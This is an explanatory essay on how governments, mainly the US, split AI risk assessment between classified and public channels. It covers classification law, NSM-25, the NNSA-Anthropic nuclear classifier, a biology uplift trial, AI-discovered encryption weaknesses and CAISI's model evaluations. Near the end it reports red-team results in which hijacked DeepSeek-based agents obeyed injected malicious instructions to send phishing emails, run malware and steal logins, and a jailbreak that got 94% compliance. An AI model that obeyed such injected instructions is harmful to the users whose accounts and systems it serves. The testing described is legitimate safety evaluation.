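# Classified and public channels for national AI risk assessments

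## What is a national AI risk assessment, and what makes it classified or public?

A national AI risk assessment is a government's judgement of how likely a danger from artificial intelligence is and how serious it would be. It gives the evidence for that judgement and states how confident its writers are. The danger might be criminals using an AI model to break into hospital networks, or a small group using one to help build a weapon. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

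Some of the evidence relevant to a national AI risk assessment is secret, such as a foreign intelligence service's plans, how a nuclear weapon works, or which flaws in a power grid are still unrepaired. A government can write a secret assessment using everything it knows, a public one using only what it is willing to disclose, or some mixture of the two. That choice determines who can read the assessment and find its mistakes. The United States has tried more than one mixture for AI since 2024, and intelligence agencies have faced the same choice for much longer.

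### Capability and risk

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, testers might give a model a hundred programs with known flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. That count is only one input to a risk assessment. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such results "alone cannot express risk", because risk means the probability of harm together with its severity.

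To turn the count into an estimate of risk, an assessor has to work out who would misuse the model, what those people can already do without it, and how well their targets defend themselves. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, lists similar factors: how easily and cheaply attackers could adopt the capability, how the two sides' resources compare, and how large the harm could be. The paper still recommends that developers use capability as a stand-in for risk, because a full assessment is so hard. It suggests using a scale from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which grades cyber tasks by the expertise they require, from a technical non-expert's to that of a state's own hackers.

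This shortcut makes sense for a company deciding who can use a model, but less sense for a government, because two countries with different defences can face very different risks from the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review written for policymakers, similarly cautions that risks may take different forms in countries with different institutions and infrastructure.

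Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability scores can be too low because testers may allow a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also shift the score. Even so, capability evaluation is the dominant method for analysing AI risk, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A government that announces it has "assessed" a model may have only tested its capabilities.

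### What classification means

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526*, signed by President Barack Obama in 2009, sets the general rules. An authorised official may classify information if they can identify or describe the damage its release could do to national security. The three levels are Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Several fit AI work well, including weapons of mass destruction, intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, and infrastructure vulnerabilities.

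The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide an error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and it requires them to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it. However, they may classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. This could matter a good deal for AI testing, because a full list of what a model does well would help an attacker even if any one result is harmless.

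To read classified material, a person needs a clearance (an official finding that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know". The executive branch decides whether someone has a need to know, meaning that they require the particular information for a lawful government task. A biologist with a clearance therefore has no general right to browse files on cyber attacks. Because the executive branch makes this decision, it also largely controls who can check the secret assessments it writes.

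Agencies put the most sensitive material in compartments, which only a small group can access, even among people with the right clearance. This protects sources, but it can also keep a report from the people best able to judge it. In 2002, British defence experts did not see an important report on Iraq's weapons because of such restrictions, according to the UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005).

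The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear weapons knowledge in a separate legal category, Restricted Data. The Energy Department's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define it as all data, except what the government has since released, on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that fuels them), and the use of that material to produce energy. Ordinary information becomes secret when an official decides that it should, but new information that fits this definition counts as secret from the start, until the department's director of classification rules on it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the common phrase "born secret" for such information.

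Restricted Data has no automatic release date, whereas ordinary classified information normally has a date or event for its release, usually within 10 years and, with few exceptions, within 25. The category can even cover information that private people produced without a government contract, but only if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy decides so in writing and gives public notice. Basic physics and chemistry are presumed open, as are the general effects of nuclear weapons.

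Someone testing whether an AI chatbot can help design a nuclear bomb needs correct answers to compare its answers with, and those are likely to be Restricted Data. The testing should therefore be done by people with nuclear clearances, such as those at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after nuclear weapons knowledge.

A developer's trade secrets, such as its training methods and its model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), are confidential but not classified, because Executive Order 13526 covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls. The government can still withhold them, since the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request official records, has an exception for trade secrets. Executive Order 14409 (2026), which invites companies to give the government early access to their most capable models,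 also provides for confidentiality and intellectual-property terms. The results of the government's own tests are government information, so officials can classify them. An AI assessment may therefore contain both classified information and trade secrets, and declassifying it would not make the trade secrets public.

### Four arrangements

Governments have combined secret and open work in four main ways.

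- The assessment is wholly classified. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".
- The assessment is classified, and the government releases a public version. In 2007 US intelligence officials published the main conclusions of a secret estimate on Iran's nuclear programme.
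- The assessment is public and has a classified annex. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the total requested for national intelligence, $81.9 billion, and leaves the detailed sums to an annex.
- Separate open and classified bodies work side by side. National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, gave AI testing to the civilian US AI Safety Institute and had it help the National Security Agency (NSA) develop classified cyber tests, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes.

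When a public report has a classified annex, the open text is the original document, and readers can see that something is missing and roughly where. A public version has been selected from the original or rewritten, so outsiders cannot tell whether the emphasis has shifted. Executive Order 13526 tells officials to use a classified addendum whenever practicable if the secrets make up only a small part of a document. An annex can still hold a lot, such as the Senate committee's secret schedule of spending, which has the legal status of public law.

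An advantage of running separate bodies is that secrecy in one field need not spread to the others. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) raises a similar "hybrid" for outside testing of company models, in which evaluations that depend on national-security information would stay private and those in less sensitive fields would be more open.

### Estimates, key judgments and the JIC

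The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the intelligence agencies on a major question, is the nearest thing to a national risk assessment in American intelligence. *Intelligence Estimates* (Best, 2008), a guide for members of Congress, describes how an NIE is produced. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts, circulates terms of reference. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies negotiate over it, and the agency heads then consider the result. An agency that disagrees can include its alternate view. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. It opens with key judgments, a short section that states the main conclusions and the confidence in each. When a government publishes any part of an estimate, it usually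 publishes this section.

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) agrees on the assessments that ministers receive. An Assessments Staff drafts them from open sources and every kind of intelligence. The committee normally aims to present the most likely case, and to say clearly when it is presenting the worst case instead. Its name also appeared on the 2002 public dossier about Iraq, which the government used to argue for its policy. British officials have since promised to keep such advocacy separate from assessment.

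An NIE covers foreign developments but does not compare foreign capabilities with American ones, a limitation that matters for AI. Best gives an example from late 1990, when intelligence assessments (though not an NIE) predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground fighting ended within days. A former staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee complained that nobody had told the committee about the American side, including the plan to use stealth aircraft. An AI assessment that described attackers but not the state of the defences would be open to the same error.

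### Who reads an assessment

A head of government has to make decisions, often quickly, and needs a clear judgement with an honest statement of how certain it is. Secrecy is only a small disadvantage for this reader.

Legislators need enough detail to write laws, approve spending and question officials, and secrecy makes this work harder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each member of the House may have at most two personal staff with clearances, and those staff may not have access to compartmented intelligence. A representative who reads a compartmented assessment of AI therefore cannot discuss it with personal staff and must turn to committee staff or the agencies.

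Developers need to know which behaviour caused concern and in which test, so that they can change the model. Infrastructure operators need to know what to repair and how urgently, but they usually don't need to know who the likely attacker is. Executive Order 14409 names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among these operators. Scientists need enough detail about the method and data to repeat the work, and Ziosi and colleagues find that even published safety evaluations often lack it. Voters need to know, in plain words, what the assessment concludes and how sure the government is. They also need some reason to trust the people who wrote it, since few voters will check it themselves.

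### The tradeoff

Classification increases the evidence available to the assessor. It reduces the number and the independence of the people able to check the result.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is one of the more open assessments. More than 100 independent experts contributed to it, and reviewers from universities, companies, governments and civil society commented on it. It relies on evidence published before December 2025, so anyone can follow its sources, but it cannot draw on intelligence that no government has released. A compartmented estimate can use that intelligence, but people without access cannot check its sources.

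Whether a classified or a public assessment does better depends on where the decisive evidence is. Best judges that National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) are most valuable on subjects that involve sensitive collection or that outside experts know little about. On broad subjects, such as the future of democracy in a region, they may be no better than the work of leading academics, which some observers attribute to other scholars not being able to challenge them. AI doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a hostile state's plans for using a model are secret, while companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about how models behave.

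The tradeoff between security and scrutiny is not fixed. A few independent outsiders with clearances may catch errors that a large staff inside one agency would miss. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes secure facilities and procedures that could let outside testers examine models closely with limited risk to security. It also notes that existing arrangements fall short of what is possible.

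An assessment can also be secret without being politically independent, or the reverse. US law requires national intelligence to be independent of political considerations, and most of it is secret. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote in 1987 that its late director William Casey had more than once approved an estimate he personally disagreed with. But interests can influence secret work too. Best notes that agency perspectives can shape a judgement about a threat when that judgement affects the size of the armed forces. The Iraq dossier was public, and it also served a government's case.

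AI testing has a similar problem, even with no classified material involved. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many audits that developers called "external", the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. The remedies they list include pooled funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

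## What can a classified assessment find out that a public one cannot?

Officials who want to assess AI in secret have five main arguments, which support very different amounts of secrecy. Only people with clearances see the intelligence on what adversaries intend and can do. Judging a chatbot's answers about nuclear weapons may require Restricted Data. Test questions lose their value once they are public, because models may train on them. A published finding can help an attacker. And developers may tell a government more if it promises to keep the information confidential. Another common argument, that analysts write more candidly in secret, is about how people behave inside agencies.

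### What adversaries intend

Tests of a model don't reveal whether a foreign intelligence service is using it, or which networks that service wants to get into. Intercepted messages and human sources sometimes do, but only cleared staff see this intelligence. The October 2024 memorandum on AI called for using such intelligence to assess biological threats. It told the Department of Homeland Security to supply threat information that would help agencies interpret test results, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024).

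However, a government can often release a conclusion without its source. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned publicly that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be only months away. Chan (2026), in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems as cybersecurity fears*, reports that in December the NSA said openly that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. A bank can act on either warning without knowing who supplied the intelligence, but an outsider who doubts the warning cannot check it.

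Intelligence is also less useful when the danger comes from someone no agency is watching. If the worry is that a person with no record and little training could use a chatbot to make a weapon, there may be no plans to intercept. The assessor then needs to know how much the chatbot helps an ordinary person, which an experiment can measure.

### Nuclear weapons and the NNSA

The argument from secret expertise is strongest for nuclear weapons, because the answers a tester needs for comparison are likely to be Restricted Data. The 2024 memorandum gave the NNSA the lead in testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024).

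By then the NNSA had been working for some months with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. From April 2024 NNSA experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning they tried to get dangerous answers out of it, and they later moved on to a newer version. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

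After a year of this, the two sides began to build a defence. It was a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails, and Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) records. The problem was that the NNSA couldn't hand over its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they got around this:

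1. NNSA staff drew on their red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
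4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic made changes and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These are good figures from a small test. Together they imply that just under three quarters of the prompts were worrying, so if the total was near 300, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Since harmless conversations about nuclear topics far outnumber harmful ones, even a much lower rate could mean that most alarms are false.

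The classifier raised some false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged prompts from the company's red team, who didn't know it was running.

Classified knowledge therefore produced something useful outside the classified world, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The public got a safeguard and its test scores, but Anthropic's account leaves out what the NNSA learned about Claude itself, such as how much it could help a weapons programme. Outsiders also can't judge whether the indicators are the right ones.

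### The novice biology trial

No biological information is automatically classified from the moment it is created, as nuclear weapons data is. Outsiders can also mistake secret biological testing for a weapons programme. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that the 2024 memorandum called for safeguards against this misunderstanding.

Researchers have meanwhile publicly tested one of the most sensitive questions, whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates and all with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety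 classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

The researchers set five tasks that together imitate the process, and gave participants safety training but no instruction in how to do the work. Participants could largely choose which tasks to attempt, but they had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. The people assessing the samples didn't know who had used AI. The team registered its main measure of success, completing the three core tasks, before the trial began.

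Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

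The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The team chose its size by assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill at using them keep improving. A trial of novices is also weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist.

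People had mostly argued in theory about whether high scores on biology tests carry over to the laboratory, and the study by Hong and colleagues answered that question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. An official who had seen only those figures would have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

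Outsiders have since rechecked the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Models from 2026 give better advice. If bad advice was holding the novices back, newer models could help them a good deal more than the original result suggests. Far fewer people could have noticed this if the trial had been classified.

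Before Hong and colleagues published their study, an advisory board that included experts in national security, virology and biosecurity considered the risks of publication and authorised it. So a team can screen a sensitive study without classifying it.

### Secret test questions

When a test's questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident. The model can then repeat answers it has memorised, and an assessor will think it more capable than it is. If the test measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, training on it instead makes the model look safer than it is.

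This is a good reason to hide the questions, but testers can do that without a secrecy law. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) describe 20 tasks that their company, Gamow Labs, built from real laboratory records. In each task, an AI agent sees the evidence that scientists had at some point in a project and must decide what to do next. The company kept the tasks private but published its method and the scores. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria.

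Readers can't judge whether hidden questions are any good, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers may still see them. A government that worries about the developer seeing the questions needs a contract with it, or a secure environment like the one the NNSA used.

If nobody has yet found the answers to a test, such as how to break a particular cipher, the whole test can be public because models can't memorise the answers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for models to attack, which Anthropic built with academics from three universities.

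### Findings that help an attacker

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, has been the hardest case of 2026. Anthropic published one set of findings in July and withheld another in December.

The July findings included an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Browsers use such schemes to check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find signature schemes that would be secure even against quantum computers ("post-quantum"). It had survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in the field worked with the Claude Mythos Preview model and found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

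The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For a small version of the scheme, the expected computation needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, gave advance copies of its paper to the US government and industry partners, and published the paper with working code on 28 July. No one had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no real systems, and the people choosing a standard learned about the weakness in time. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could easily check the result by running the code and watching it recover keys. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at public code-breaking, because so many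 new standards were still under consideration.

Some results are harder to check. Anthropic also published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. If a finding like that is secret, few people are available to check it.

Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with an immediate effect on real systems. A case closer to that was already developing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics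 that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

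The reasons for withholding these findings were much stronger than they would have been for HAWK. This cryptography protects working systems, and replacing it is slow. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had originally planned. Replacement also wouldn't protect old messages. If adversaries are storing encrypted data, as the NSA says, a published method could let them decrypt messages from years ago. Unlike an ordinary software flaw, this kind can still matter after everyone has installed the repair, for as long as the stored messages are sensitive.

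Withholding the details also caused confusion. On the same day as the joint announcement, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the encryption can be broken, but only with an enormous amount of computing, which fits VandeHei's account. People who had only the official notices couldn't have worked that out. Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply after the warning. Its owners still couldn't learn from the companies' statement whether the discoveries affected the mathematics behind its signatures.

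The government was able to tell people what to do without describing the flaw. In published guidance, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Anthropic and OpenAI added that NIST's post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

The larger dispute is whether the research should continue. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all three had paused, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The sources also said that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and wanted to see significant findings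 first. The US government has not restricted cryptography so tightly since the 1990s, when it tried and failed to control the use and export of encryption programs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against any slowdown in discovery. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT and a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. She supports caution in disclosing a finding, particularly when people need time to assess it and protect their systems, but sees slowing discovery itself as a separate matter. Cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and hostile testing, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of companies.

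This argument has some support from December, when two companies independently found weaknesses. A third might do the same, and defenders would be worse off if an adversary found such weaknesses first. The best reply is that a pause would leave less research to steal, and some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei. Whether a pause helps therefore depends on how far ahead the American companies are and how well they guard their results. A pause would mostly delay defenders if rivals are close behind, but if rivals are far behind and the companies' security is poor, even a year's pause could let many organisations replace their encryption before rivals learn of the weaknesses. The public has little evidence on either point, so Goldwasser's case for careful disclosure is easier to accept than the case against any pause.

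### What developers share in confidence

The December episode is also the best evidence that confidentiality encourages developers to talk. The companies reported serious weaknesses to the government, and the weaknesses stayed secret for months.

It's less clear that they would have stayed silent otherwise. Anthropic also gave officials advance copies of the HAWK research, which it was about to publish. A promise to keep a finding quiet until an agreed date may often be enough, and the government can protect trade secrets without classifying them.

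Confidentiality can also hide the government's own decisions. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The reason for this secrecy isn't clear, since officials could disclose that they stopped a release without revealing a company's trade secrets.

### Hiding the whole or a part

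The strongest reason to keep a whole assessment secret is that it describes a flaw nobody can yet fix, because attackers who learn that the flaw exists will know it is worth looking for. This reason is weaker once officials can recommend a fix, since they then mainly need to keep the method secret. Complete secrecy can also be justified when the assessment relies on threat intelligence that so few people knew that publishing the conclusion alone would reveal the source. More often, it is enough to leave out the source.

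When officials test a model's nuclear knowledge, they usually have good reason to keep the questions, the correct answers and the model's responses secret. They can still report how much the model would help someone build a weapon without explaining how the weapon works. They might reasonably delay even that report while a model that gives dangerous help is still available, since it would show people seeking that help which model to use.

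The other two arguments justify keeping only parts of an assessment secret. The risk of contaminating training data is a reason to hide test questions, and developers' confidentiality is a reason to hide trade secrets and users' data.

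## How did the 2024 US memorandum divide AI testing between open and classified channels?

In October 2024, President Joe Biden divided US testing of frontier models between open and classified channels in section 3.3 of National Security Memorandum 25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A civilian institute would do the open testing and deal with the companies, while agencies with intelligence or weapons knowledge would do classified testing in their own fields. President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

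### Who would test what

The civilian body was the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST in the Commerce Department. Biden made it the government's main point of contact for AI developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before their release. The tests would cover a model's ability to help with cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. They would also cover autonomy, including whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself or automate the building of other dangerous models. Where appropriate, the institute would also look at threats to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

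The NSA was to build fast, systematic classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up cyber attacks. The Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, was to do the same for nuclear weapons and radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear risk was the only field that Biden explicitly excluded from the institute's responsibilities.

The NNSA had to be able to run both classified and unclassified tests at its facilities, including tests that use Restricted Data, and to bring in a company's model securely. It would have 30 days after receiving a model to finish a first evaluation. Its staff would test the model as it arrived and, where appropriate, after extra training or other changes that might make it more capable. This partly addresses Ziosi and colleagues' warning that tests can underestimate a model.

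For biology and chemistry, Biden ordered a plan and a pilot project before any full programme of classified tests. The plan had to cover which evaluations to prioritise and how large they should be.

| Agency | Risk | Channel | Task and deadline, counted from 24 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Cyber, biological, chemical, autonomy | Unclassified | Seek to test at least two models before release: 180 days |
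| NSA | Cyber | Classified | Build a testing capability: 120 days |
| Energy Department, through the NNSA | Nuclear, radiological | Classified and unclassified | Seek to build a testing capability: 120 days; complete first evaluations: 180 days |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Biological, chemical | Classified | Draw up a roadmap: 210 days |
| Energy Department | Biological, chemical | Classified | Start a pilot project: 270 days |

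The earliest of these deadlines was 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office, so carrying out Biden's plan was up to Trump's administration. The plan also depended on the companies, because Biden made the classified testing of their models voluntary as well.

Three of the risks appear in both channels, and this overlap could be useful. If the institute and the NSA tested the same model for cyber risk and reached very different results, one of them had probably missed something, and officials with access to both sets of results could find out which.

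### Where the results would go

Every agency that tested AI systems, or paid for such tests, had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, while still following the rules that protect classified information. The institute was supposed to collect all the results, but how much it learned would depend on how many of its staff had the right access.

The institute would also tell developers about the risks it found and suggest fixes before they released a model. If any agency decided that a model could be used to significantly harm public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the company. Section 3.3 has no procedure for turning a classified finding into a version that engineers without clearances can read. The NNSA and Anthropic had to work out their own method when they built their nuclear classifier.

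The memorandum required two annual reports to the president, sent through the national security adviser, with the first of each due by 21 July 2025. In one, the institute would summarise its findings, the fixes models had needed and how well those fixes worked. In the other, the Energy Department would summarise its nuclear evaluations and recommend any corrective action, including steps to stop a model from revealing Restricted Data. Both reports had to include an assessment of whether the testing methods were good enough. This was sensible, because a president told that a model passed a test needs to know how much the test can detect.

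Section 3.3 did not require anyone to publish the findings from unclassified testing or send them to Congress, so the institute could keep them within the government.

Other parts of the White House memorandum required the institute to publish guidance for developers on testing and managing risks. Several agencies would, where appropriate, publish warnings about known weaknesses in AI systems. The government would also publish a framework for its own use of AI in national security, and departments would release their detailed guidance where feasible. The public could therefore read how to test a model without learning the results of the government's own tests. The memorandum also had a classified annex, which covered subjects such as countering adversaries' use of AI.

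The institute could still publish results, and it sometimes did. NIST's list of the institute's publications includes a pre-deployment test it conducted with its British counterpart, UK AISI. But publication was the institute's choice, and it probably also depended on the goodwill of developers, who could refuse to take part in later tests.

The larger gap was section 3.3's almost exclusive focus on capability evaluations. It ordered Homeland Security to supply threat information for biological and chemical tests but not for cyber ones. Biden also did not ask anyone to combine the test results with intelligence and the state of the country's defences into a single judgement of how likely and how serious the dangers were, so a president could have received both annual reports without getting a national AI risk assessment.

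### The TRAINS taskforce

Four weeks after Biden issued the memorandum, the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which might fill this gap. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce would develop new tests, red-team models and carry out joint national security risk assessments. The institute chaired it, and the first members included the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. More than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026.

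The TRAINS taskforce gave civilian testers regular contact with colleagues who worked on classified problems. That could help them choose better open tests even if they never saw the classified results. The government did not promise in its announcement to publish the joint assessments, so the taskforce was mainly a way to share knowledge inside the government.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

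In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST and remained the companies' main contact, according to that month's announcements (NIST, 2025). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that in September Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", and the centre's page is now titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

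The centre's work changed along with its name. According to its page, it is still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical risks. The page no longer mentions autonomy or civil rights. It adds assessments of foreign models, including whether they contain hidden malicious behaviour, and of how the United States is doing in international competition. Staff are also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

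These duties can conflict. A testing body has to be willing to report that a foreign model is better or cheaper than an American one, and that is harder for an office that also has to promote American technology.

Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan also told CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China, which the memorandum had not required. Developers and officials could still keep findings about unreleased American models to themselves.

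CAISI had used this channel three times by May 2026. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* then covered a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November 2025. CAISI found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but behind the leading American ones. In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

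The institute and CAISI also published work on methods in these years. NIST lists a second draft of guidelines on misuse, research on the security of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks), and a paper on the statistics of model testing. Outside researchers could criticise and reuse this work, but it doesn't include results from the government's own tests of unreleased models.

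### The 2025 DeepSeek evaluation

The first DeepSeek report got the most attention. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against leading American models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

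NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that tried to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
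- When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to drop its refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

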